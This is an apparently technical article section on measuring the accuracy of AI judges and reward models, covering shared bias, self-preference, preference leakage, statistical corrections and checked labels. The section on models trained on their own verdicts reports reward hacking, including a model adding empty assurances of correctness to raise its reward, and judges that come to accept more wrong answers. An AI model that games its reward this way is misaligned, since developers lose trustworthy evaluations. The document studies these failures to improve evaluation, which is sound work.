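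## Can it notice a reward model confirming its own labels?

A latent class model cannot detect from the votes that a reward model is repeating the labels it was trained on. A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels will often agree with that judge, and the latent class model treats their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Both accuracy estimates rise as the reward model copies the judge more closely. Training a model on its own verdicts can still improve it, but the votes don't show whether it has.

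### How the loop closes

The loop has four steps:

1. An AI judge labels a set of comparisons.
2. A developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores new comparisons, and the developer uses the scores to label them or to decide which existing labels to keep.
4. The developer finds that the reward model agrees with the judge, reports this as accuracy, and trains the next reward model on the new labels.

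Nobody has to check a response at any step. Several mechanisms can inflate the apparent accuracy:

- **Self-preference:** a judge favors responses that it wrote itself.
- **Inheritance:** a model trained on a judge's answers or labels picks up the judge's tastes, and the judge then rewards it for them.
- **Confidence filtering:** a reward model keeps the labels it is sure about, including those it is confidently wrong about.
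- **A related answer key:** the "correct" answers in a benchmark come from the judge or a similar model.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) describes a typical confidence filter. The developer trains a reward model on a small labeled set, has it label new comparisons, keeps only those where its confidence is above a threshold, and retrains. The filter is needed because training on all the new labels wouldn't change the model's performance. But suppose the reward model gives longer responses two extra points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would be 88% confident that the longer of two otherwise equal responses is better. A threshold of 80% would keep all such pairs, and the next model would learn the same bias from them.

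An answer key related to one of the reward models can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge with 70% accuracy supplies the key. A reward model that is also 70% accurate but agrees with the judge on 90% of comparisons scores 90%. A better reward model, with 80% accuracy and errors independent of the judge's, scores 62%. Comparing a reward model with its competitors may not expose the problem, because the competitors can be related too. Among the top 20 models on RewardBench, Liu and colleagues found 16 that used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

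### The loop in numbers

The earlier example had two AI judges who are right 70% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. In this version, a reward model trained on the first judge's labels replaces the second judge. Over several rounds of training, the judge and the reward model start to agree more often, but neither becomes more accurate.

Let $m$ be the judge and reward model's agreement rate minus their disagreement rate. The same figure for the person and either of the other two stays at 0.24, so the three-labeler formula gives

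$$(2a_{\text{AI}}-1)^2 = \frac{m \times 0.24}{0.24} = m, \qquad (2a_{\text{person}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.24^2}{m}.$$

The last two columns below show how often the combined verdict is right when each vote is weighted according to the voter's estimated accuracy, and how often the fitted model predicts it will be right.

| Agreement of judge and reward model | Estimated accuracy of each | Estimated accuracy of the person | Combined verdict, true accuracy | Combined verdict, estimated accuracy |
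|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent errors) | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 63.4% | 73.0% | 96.1% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 98.1% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 62.1% | 70.3% | 99.6% |

The verdicts get worse as the model's confidence in them grows. By the last row, the person decides only 1% of comparisons, and the judge and the reward model decide the rest. The person's estimated accuracy falls toward 62%, the rate at which the person agrees with the other two.

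Replacing the person with a second reward model trained on the same judge would remove the only source of conflicting votes. Adding a second person would reveal that some labelers share errors, but, as an earlier section showed, not which ones.

### A belief that allows for shared bias

A developer could instead use a model that treats shared bias as a possible explanation for agreement. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, developed such a method for checking labels one at a time. It starts with an existing label and can have another labeler inspect it, obtain a new label, send the case for arbitration, accept the label or leave the case unresolved. After each result, it updates the probability of each combination of label status (correct or wrong) and shared bias (active or inactive).

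For a bias that favors the existing label, the chance that an inspector approves that label is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pm w + u d)}}.$$

The sign is plus if the label is correct and minus if it is wrong. The strength of the inspector's judgment is $w$, the strength of the bias is $d$, and $u$ is 1 if the bias is active and 0 otherwise. With $w = 1$ and $d = 2$, the chances of approval are:

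| | Bias inactive | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 73% | 95% |
| Label wrong | 27% | 73% |

A correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias are equally likely to pass. Suppose the label is wrong, the bias is active, and seven of ten inspectors approve. If the developer initially gave the label a 60% chance of being correct, a method that assumes independent errors raises this to 98.8%. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever $d$ is greater than $w$, the probability that such a method assigns to the wrong label being correct approaches 100% as inspections continue.

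If the developer also gives the bias a 25% chance of being active, the joint belief rises only to 81% after the same ten inspections and approaches 82% with unlimited inspections. Yang and colleagues prove that when $d$ is exactly twice $w$, inspections never change the relative odds of the two explanations in which the approval rate is 73%. The final belief therefore depends on the developer's starting assumptions. If the developer gave the bias a 50% chance, the belief would end at 60%, where it began. With a 1% chance, it would end above 99%, and the joint model would be nearly as misleading as the simple one.

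Exact equality is unlikely in practice, but being close to it is almost as bad. If $d$ were 2.2, it would take about 600 inspections on average to multiply the odds in favor of the true explanation by ten.

Asking a real AI judge again can give almost no information about whether its first choice was correct. Yang and colleagues examined the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that tests AI judges against human preferences. Later judgments supported the initial choice in 68.8% of cases when it was correct and 68.5% when it was wrong.

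A new label can help if the bias affects it differently. In one of the paper's examples, a new label agrees with the existing one 77% of the time if the existing label is correct and the bias is inactive, but only 40% of the time if the existing label is wrong and the bias is active. A disagreement then multiplies the odds of the second explanation by about 2.6. If the new labeler is as biased as the inspectors, relative to the strength of its judgment, the new label adds no information. A reward model trained on the judge's labels could easily have this problem.

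The joint belief also matters for choosing the next step. Yang and colleagues construct two cases in which the label has a 50% chance of being correct and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. In one, nearly all the probability is on the two explanations that inspection can't separate, so the best action is to get a new label. In the other, inspection works well and is the best action. Tracking the two probabilities separately would make these cases look identical.

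In simulations with heavy penalties for errors, the joint belief reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the probabilities separately. In one setting with two biases, it accepted a wrong label 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the method that assumes independence. When the penalties were lower, it sometimes accepted more wrong labels than that method because it did less checking. These simulations followed JABER's own equations, and JABER was given the true values of $w$ and $d$.

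The researchers also tested JABER on 40 factual claims from the FEVER dataset, after calibrating it on 16 others. They gave 8 claims a wrong initial label, and gave the inspecting and relabeling models a background account that could be misleading. JABER made no errors, and the method that assumes independence made one. For a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, the account was off by a day, and both an inspection and a new label supported the wrong answer. JABER gave that answer a 76% chance of being correct and sent the case to arbitration, where another model looked up the evidence without seeing the account and restored the correct label.

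A fixed rule that obtained a new label and went to arbitration after any disagreement also made no errors, though it cost more. Access to evidence from outside the shared account therefore probably mattered more than the joint belief. JABER's cost advantage also depended on the penalties. When the researchers lowered them, its total loss was 19% higher than that of the method with separate probabilities.

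### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge that often chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these possibilities by comparing the judge's scores with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the true quality of each response. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to compare a judge with an independent judge, such as a human expert, and finds that judges favored both their own answers and those of models in the same family.

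Studies can overstate self-preference when they count how often a judge chooses its own answer over a better one, as they often do. These cases tend to involve questions the judge finds hard, so it may be guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured how much more often the judge chose its own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty on hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

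The correction reversed one pattern. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
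| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The largest judge looks the least biased before the correction and the most biased after it. However, three other AI models decided by majority vote which answers were "worse". If the 32-billion-parameter judge correctly preferred a good answer of its own that those models had undervalued, the test would count that as self-preference.

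Measuring judges only against one another has a similar weakness. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90% relative to other judges on one benchmark. A score of zero could mean that a judge is unbiased or that the other judges share its preference.

### Judges and the models they taught

A judge can favor an answer it did not write. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "students" against one another.

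The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, averaged over the two students. If each student won 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, its average would be 50% and the score would be 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral students | Qwen students |
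|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A positive score shows that the judges disagree in favor of their own students, but not which judge is wrong. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because GPT-4o and Llama could favor the same features in both students.

The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were the judges, 8.9% with closely related models, and 2.8% with older models from the same companies. The score was still 19–22% when a trained student produced the data for a new student, so a judge's influence can persist through an extra generation.

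Most of these experiments trained students on a teacher's answers, whereas the loop described above uses a judge's preference labels. The effect was smaller when Li and colleagues trained students directly on the teachers' preferences between pairs of responses, with a score of 5.2%. The bias was also smaller on mathematics questions than on subjective ones such as writing.

Asking a judge whether it recognizes its students' answers would not reveal the problem. In pairwise tests, the three judges identified their students' answers 30–52% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to identify a student's teacher from its answers was right 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove style differences cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

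### What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the loop on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that was correct remained about 20%.

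After training, the judge still accepted about 96% of correct answers (its sensitivity), but the share of wrong answers it rejected (its specificity) fell from 35% to 9%. A developer who had measured the judge's accuracy before training would have overestimated it afterward, because training changed which wrong answers the judge evaluated.

Judges from other companies also accepted more wrong answers after training. Zhou tested a panel of judges from three model families that accepted an answer only if every judge did. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. In the mildest run, it accepted 55% after training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, which shows that the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

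This was a severe test because Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from writing out its reasoning, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

The same kind of training can work well at first. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the same mathematics dataset and rewarded a model by its own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as after training with the true answers. Their model could write out its solutions, which may explain why it improved and Zhou's didn't.

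After much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it was correct. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent this, but giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the prompts largely did.

Self-training can also improve a reward model that compares responses. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each pair eight times and combined these votes with the labels it had given the pair in earlier rounds. They then trained the model to match the combined label, without using any human labels. The model also received a small reward for explanations that resembled its other explanations of the same pair. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after training on existing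 labels.

This gain doesn't seem to come from testing against a related answer key. The score rose by only 0.3 points on RMB, a benchmark with labels based on GPT-4's ratings, which people then verified, but by 3.9 points on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

Suppose a reward model gives the right answer on 80% of attempts for four fifths of comparisons, but on only 30% of attempts for the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If it learns to always give its own most frequent answer, its accuracy rises to 80%. Two attempts at the same comparison used to agree 66% of the time, and now they always agree. But the model is now wrong every time on the misleading comparisons, and repeating the question can no longer reveal those mistakes.

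Solving the problem separately can expose some of these errors. When Zhou told a judge to recompute each answer and then compare, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking. This method also prevented the inflation when it was used as the reward during training. It suits problems with a single short answer, but two good pieces of advice can differ completely, so a response that doesn't match the judge's own advice isn't necessarily bad.

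### What Skywork's loop took from outside

Skywork-Reward-V2, described in the first section, is the strongest case here for letting reward models help choose their own training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 on human votes from Chatbot Arena and 83.4 on a benchmark of objectively correct answers. An earlier Skywork model of the same size scored about 62 on each.

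The loop that produced these gains relied on independent human judgments, backed by web searches and, for programming questions, by running the code. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, and filtering by AI judges alone barely helped (see the first section).

Those judgments shaped every part of the process described in the first section. In the second stage, for example, a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs served as a filter. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled pairs added 0.9 points over AI judging alone.

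The value of an independent filter is easy to calculate. Suppose the existing labels are 70% accurate and a developer keeps only those that a filter agrees with:

| Filter | Labels kept | Kept labels that are right | Discarded labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, agrees with 90% of labels | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 62% | 90% | 63% |

Reversing the discarded labels would gain nothing with the first filter, because half of them are right. With the second filter, most of the discarded labels are wrong, so reversing them would make most of them right. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs their pipeline had discarded, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The score on human votes rose by 2.5 points and on objective answers by 3.8. This suggests that their filters had information that the original labels lacked.

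The independence was incomplete because the human labelers could consult AI assistants. The second stage also had no human labelers, so the gold reward model had to apply what it had learned to pairs nobody had checked. If the human labelers had consistently overvalued a confident tone, for example, the gold model could have learned the same preference and used it to select training data.

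## What information beyond the votes is needed, and how much?

A developer needs some comparisons whose correct answers come from outside the panel. About thirty are usually enough to distinguish a 70%-accurate AI judge from a 95%-accurate one, which may be impossible with panel votes alone, however many there are. Measuring a win rate to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of these comparisons, and using AI judges rarely reduces that number by more than half.

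### Thirty checked comparisons

In the earlier example with two AI judges and two people, the votes fitted judges with 70% accuracy and judges with about 95% accuracy equally well. Suppose the developer picks 30 comparisons at random, establishes the right answers independently, and counts how often one judge was right. A judge with 70% accuracy would be right on 21 of them on average, and one with 95% accuracy on 28 or 29. A cutoff of 26 separates the two well:

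| Judge's true accuracy | Chance of 26 or more right | Chance of 25 or fewer right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 95% | 98.4% | 1.6% |

Mistakes provide most of the evidence for telling the two judges apart, because the weaker judge is six times as likely to make one, while the better judge is only 1.36 times as likely to give a right answer. If a judge had to get at least 9 of 10 comparisons right to be classified as the better one, the weaker judge would pass 15% of the time and the better judge would fail 9% of the time.

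Finer distinctions require many more checked comparisons. To keep both error rates at 5%, a developer would need about 200 to tell 70% accuracy from 80%, and about 860 to tell 70% from 75%.

The developer can check fewer comparisons by choosing those where the two explanations differ most, which are disputes between the two judges and the two people. The judges are right in 14% of these disputes under one explanation and 99% under the other. If the developer checks five of them and sides with whichever pair was right more often, the chance of choosing the wrong explanation is at most 2.2%. This shortcut ignores the intermediate explanations.

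Selective checking also distorts estimates of overall accuracy. Suppose each judge is 70% accurate, and the developer checks half of the disputes but only a tenth of the other comparisons. Each judge is right on 14% of the disputes and 83% of the rest, so its accuracy on the checked comparisons is only 46%. Counting each checked dispute twice and each of the other checked comparisons ten times brings the estimate back to 70%.

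To calculate these weights, the developer needs to know how likely each comparison was to be checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes a medical correction that assumes doctors decided whom to refer for the definitive test based only on the result of the test under study. If human checkers skip the comparisons they find hardest and don't report it, the records won't contain the information the developer needs to correct for the skipping.

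### A reference standard for some of the cases

Checked labels can also improve a latent class model of the whole dataset. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that the wrong model of shared errors can bias the estimates. As a compromise, they proposed in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008) fitting the model to all the patients but using the true condition of those who have had the definitive test. For preferences, the likelihood would use only the known answer for each checked comparison and sum over both possible answers for the rest.

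Albert and Dodd found that checking some of the cases makes it easier to choose between models of shared errors. They studied both random checking and checking that depended on the test results. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, checking even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

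How small the percentage checked can be depends on the data. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, point out that Albert and Dodd's simulations gave all six tests the same sensitivity and specificity. Their own simulations used five tests with different error rates for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and a reference standard that was always right. The hardest setting had 250 people, 8% of them infected, and a hidden trait that affected all the tests. Without any checks, the average estimates of sensitivity ranged from 40 points too low to 20 points too high. The different models could still agree with one another, so a developer can't substitute such agreement for checks.

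Checking 20% of people helped greatly, but some sensitivity estimates in the small samples were still off by up to 10 points. With 1,000 people, the remaining bias was potentially negligible. Choosing the wrong model of dependence harmed the estimates much less than having no checks.

The number of checks for each true answer matters more than the percentage of cases checked. Checking 20% of 250 people gives 50 checks, but only about four of those people would be infected, and only they provide direct evidence about sensitivity. When "yes" means that the first response is better, a developer can avoid this problem by randomizing the order of responses. The problem returns when "yes" is rare, such as when a judge looks for an unusual safety fault.

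### Two ways to correct a win rate

Often a developer wants to know how often model M's responses are better than model N's, and has an AI judge's votes on thousands of comparisons. Suppose the judge votes for M in 60% of them. With a vote for M counted as "yes", its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. The Rogan–Gladen correction of 1978 takes the observed rate $p$ and solves the straight-line formula from the two-judge method for the true rate:

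$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = 50\%.$$

M's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors. With these error rates, the judge overstates M's win rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the true rate on the checked comparisons, then subtracts that gap from the judge's rate on the rest:

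$$\text{estimate} = p - (\text{judge's rate on checked set} - \text{true rate on checked set}).$$

Suppose the judge votes for M in 62% of 200 checked comparisons, and M's response is really better in 51%. The judge overstates M's win rate by 11 points, so the estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

PPI++ refines this method by starting from the true rate on the checked set and adding a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's rates on the unchecked and checked sets. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's labels. The best value here is about 0.625, which gives 51 + 0.625 × (60 − 62), or about 49.8%.

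Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They prove that, in large random samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen if the judge is better than chance. They also prove that no method can beat PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ when the votes and answers are binary, unless it uses further information or assumptions. Their formulas give these standard errors for the example above, with 200 checked comparisons and an unlimited number of AI votes:

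| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Checked labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 points |
| PPI | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the checked labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate directly how often M wins.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of each set as checked, which is only 41 to 49 comparisons, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. Uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate in several cases. The corrected 90% intervals were on average this wide:

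| Method | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | 27–30 points |

The paper does not compare these widths with those from the checked votes alone. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the AI judges do not seem to have narrowed it. The judges were weak on this task, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 114% and 146%, where 100% is chance.

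Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen, because it still works when M's win rate differs between the checked set and the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose a developer reuses an old checked set in which M's responses were better 80% of the time. With the same error rates, the judge would vote for M in 78% of that set, understating M's win rate by 2 points. In the new set, M's true win rate is 50% but the judge votes for M 60% of the time. PPI would add the 2 points to 60% and report 62%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%. PPI and PPI++ are better when the developer draws the checked comparisons at random from the set being measured.

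### How many labels can a judge save?

Free AI votes can't replace checked labels indefinitely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for binary scores, even the best unbiased correction makes each checked label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Beyond a certain point, extra AI votes only make the judge's own rate more precise, and the uncertainty about its errors remains.

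For two evenly matched models and a judge who is equally accurate whichever response is better, $\rho$ is twice the accuracy minus one. The limit then works out as follows:

| Judge's accuracy | Most that one checked label can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 5.3 labels |

At about 85%, the best correction doubles the value of the labels, but Rogan–Gladen does only as well as using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough for Rogan–Gladen to match the labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the judge's task is easier.

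Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of checked labels needed by at most half. On a question with two options, this condition means that the judge is no better at answering than the model it marks. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number by three quarters.

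The condition doesn't cover two evenly matched models, because a useful judge is right more often than either model wins. In practice, the savings were small there too. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the limit stayed below two labels for all six. On a multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a far weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but not enough to raise the limit above two for models better than the judge.

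A judge that often agrees with the true answers doesn't necessarily reduce the number of checked labels needed. Suppose M's responses are better in 90% of comparisons, and a judge votes for M 90% of the time at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and its votes give the right win rate, but they are uncorrelated with the truth. A developer who doesn't know that this win rate happens to be right would need as many checked labels as without the judge. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limits apply to crowd workers whose majority vote differs from the intended standard.

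Developers with many judges must also decide whether to keep the weak ones. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li used checked labels to adjust the panel's probabilities so that, for example, answers given a 90% probability would be right about 90% of the time. With about 30 or more checked labels, keeping all the judges usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate three, five or ten. A weak judge's disagreement can be a sign that a comparison is uncertain, even if it shouldn't change the verdict.

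The size of the gain is doubtful. Li measures log loss, which is at least 0.69 for each wrong verdict and is averaged over all comparisons. A reported loss of 0.016 would therefore require the panel to be right about 98% of the time, but the unadjusted panel was right 74% of the time on that benchmark. For choosing the better response, Li's unadjusted results show the opposite, since keeping only the three most accurate judges raised accuracy from 74% to 80%.

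### When the judge's errors depend on the items

A checked set measures a judge's average error rates on that set, and these may not apply to another model's responses. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Their judge decides whether each run succeeded. If the checked set gives sensitivity $s_0$ and specificity $t_0$, but the true values for a new agent are $s$ and $t$, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of its success rate $\theta$ is off by

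$$\frac{\theta(s - s_0) + (1-\theta)(t_0 - t)}{s_0 + t_0 - 1}.$$

In the earlier example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% on the new comparisons would lower the estimate from 50% to about 42%. Errors like this can put two models in the wrong order if their real win rates differ by less than the errors do.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on web-browsing tasks. The judges recognized 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% among the longest third. The short and long runs also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents gave results between 19 points too low and 10 points too high.

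One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of item, and an extension in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same idea. Separate estimates quickly increase the number of labels needed. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 checked labels adequately covered kinds that made up only 21% of the new agents' runs. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to only 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points.

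Checking a random 12% of each agent's own runs reduced the average error to about 2 points. The method predicts the result of every run from the judge's verdict and other features, then corrects the average using the checked runs, each weighted by one over its chance of selection. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the developer controls the selection. In a test with four simulated agents, the Rogan–Gladen correction never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts, even with the judge's exact average error rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, compared with 94–95% for random checking.

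Developers also need a rule for when to stop checking. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stop when it looks decisive, they can stop because of a chance fluctuation. In 200 simulated sequences of 3,000 runs, the ordinary interval contained the true value at every look in only 54% of the sequences. A wider interval designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%.

### Planted pairs and altered responses

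Developers can also make comparisons with known answers. They might copy a correct response, change one number so that it becomes false, and place the pair among ordinary comparisons. They can also take pairs with objectively correct answers from a benchmark such as *JudgeBench*. Li used 350 of its pairs. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark, object that most tests of AI judges focus on agreement with human preferences.

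A planted pair tests only for the kind of mistake the developer thought to plant. A judge might catch 95% of altered numbers but choose correctly in only 70% of ordinary comparisons, where the faults are subtler. Thirty planted pairs with altered numbers would then make the judge look 95% accurate. Ameur and colleagues' formula describes the resulting error in a win rate when the planted pairs are used as the checked set.

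Having a judge vote again on an altered pair can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows which response is better. If a judge sees a pair in both orders and chooses whichever response comes first, exactly one of its two votes is right. A judge that does this on 20% of pairs can't have an average accuracy above 90% over the two orders. The developer can also pad one response with sentences that add nothing and count how many votes switch to it. If several judges switch on the same pairs, length is probably one source of their shared errors.

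If labelers switch to a response after a developer adds empty text to it, the developer knows that better quality didn't cause the switch. The original votes don't provide this information. However, the added text must really be empty, because examples or warnings could make the response more useful and the switch reasonable. The developer also won't detect errors that don't depend on order, length or any other feature they change.

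### Asking labelers to predict the votes

Labelers can also provide information by predicting what others will say. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will choose it. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose response A contains a persuasive error that most people miss, and 65% vote for it. Those voters expect 85% of people to agree with them. The 35% who noticed the error and voted for B know how easy it is to miss, so they expect 70% to vote for A. The average prediction for A is

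$$0.65 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 70\% \approx 80\%.$$

A received only 65%, while B received 35% when people expected about 20%. B is therefore surprisingly popular, and the rule overturns the majority.

The rule depends on informed people understanding what others don't know. If B's voters assumed that most people shared their view and predicted 30% for A, the average prediction would be about 66%, almost exactly A's real share, and the advantage would disappear. The rule also can't select an answer that nobody gives. When every AI judge misses the same error, B gets no votes and can't be more popular than predicted. On a question of taste, a surprisingly popular answer may show only that people misjudge one another's preferences.

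Peer prediction rewards careful work without an answer key by comparing labelers' reports. A simple version pays two labelers by how much more often they agree on the same comparison than across different comparisons. If the responses appear in random order, two people with 80% accuracy and independent errors agree on 68% of shared comparisons and 50% of the time across different ones, so they earn 18 points. Someone who always picks the first response earns nothing. But the two AI judges from the earlier example, which are 70% accurate and agree on 90% of comparisons, would earn 40 points despite being less accurate.

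Peer prediction can therefore discourage random clicking but reward shared mistakes. Labelers could also coordinate on a rule, such as choosing the longer response. Zhang and colleagues' method against annotators who copied GPT-4 reduces this problem, but only when the developer already suspects the source of the shared errors.

### Who can establish the right answer?

All the calculations with checked labels assume that the checkers are right, but mistakes do limited harm if they are independent of the judge's. If the checkers are 90% accurate and err independently, a judge with 95% accuracy appears to be right 86% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy appears to be right 66% of the time. The gap between the judges shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20, which is still easy to measure with enough checks.

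Checkers' mistakes do much more harm when the judge makes the same ones. Suppose a judge is 70% accurate, and the checkers make half of its mistakes and no others. The judge then appears to be 85% accurate, and it would pass the 30-comparison test for 95% accuracy about 52% of the time instead of 3%. More checks would make the estimate more precise but leave it centered on 85%.

Human checkers who make the same errors as the AI judge need another source of evidence, such as running the code, looking up a document or measuring the result. Search tools made Skywork's human labels far more useful. Checkers should also record their answer before seeing the judge's answer, because annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions shifted their answers toward them.

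When a task is too hard for the checkers, the developer can hire experts, but their time is scarce. For example, *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models becomes harder as the organization loses access to the original experts, and that another group of evaluators would give different numbers.

A model can extend a small set of expert labels, but only the experts' own labels can count as independent checks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. With only 15 independent checks, the estimated accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

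When no available expert can judge a whole response, people may still be able to check parts of it. A person who can't write a proof may be able to run a program that verifies it, and someone who can't assess a long medical answer may be able to confirm that its sources exist. Such checks can prove a response wrong, but they establish which of two responses is better only if the checked parts decide the comparison.

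For questions of taste, a representative sample of users matters more than expertise, because the users' own votes define the answer. A random sample of 400 users would estimate the share who prefer one response over another to within about 5 percentage points. PPI can reduce the number of votes needed by using users' votes in place of checked labels. It then estimates the preferences of the population the voters came from, so votes from Chatbot Arena can correct an AI judge toward the tastes of that site's users, but not toward those of people who never visit it.
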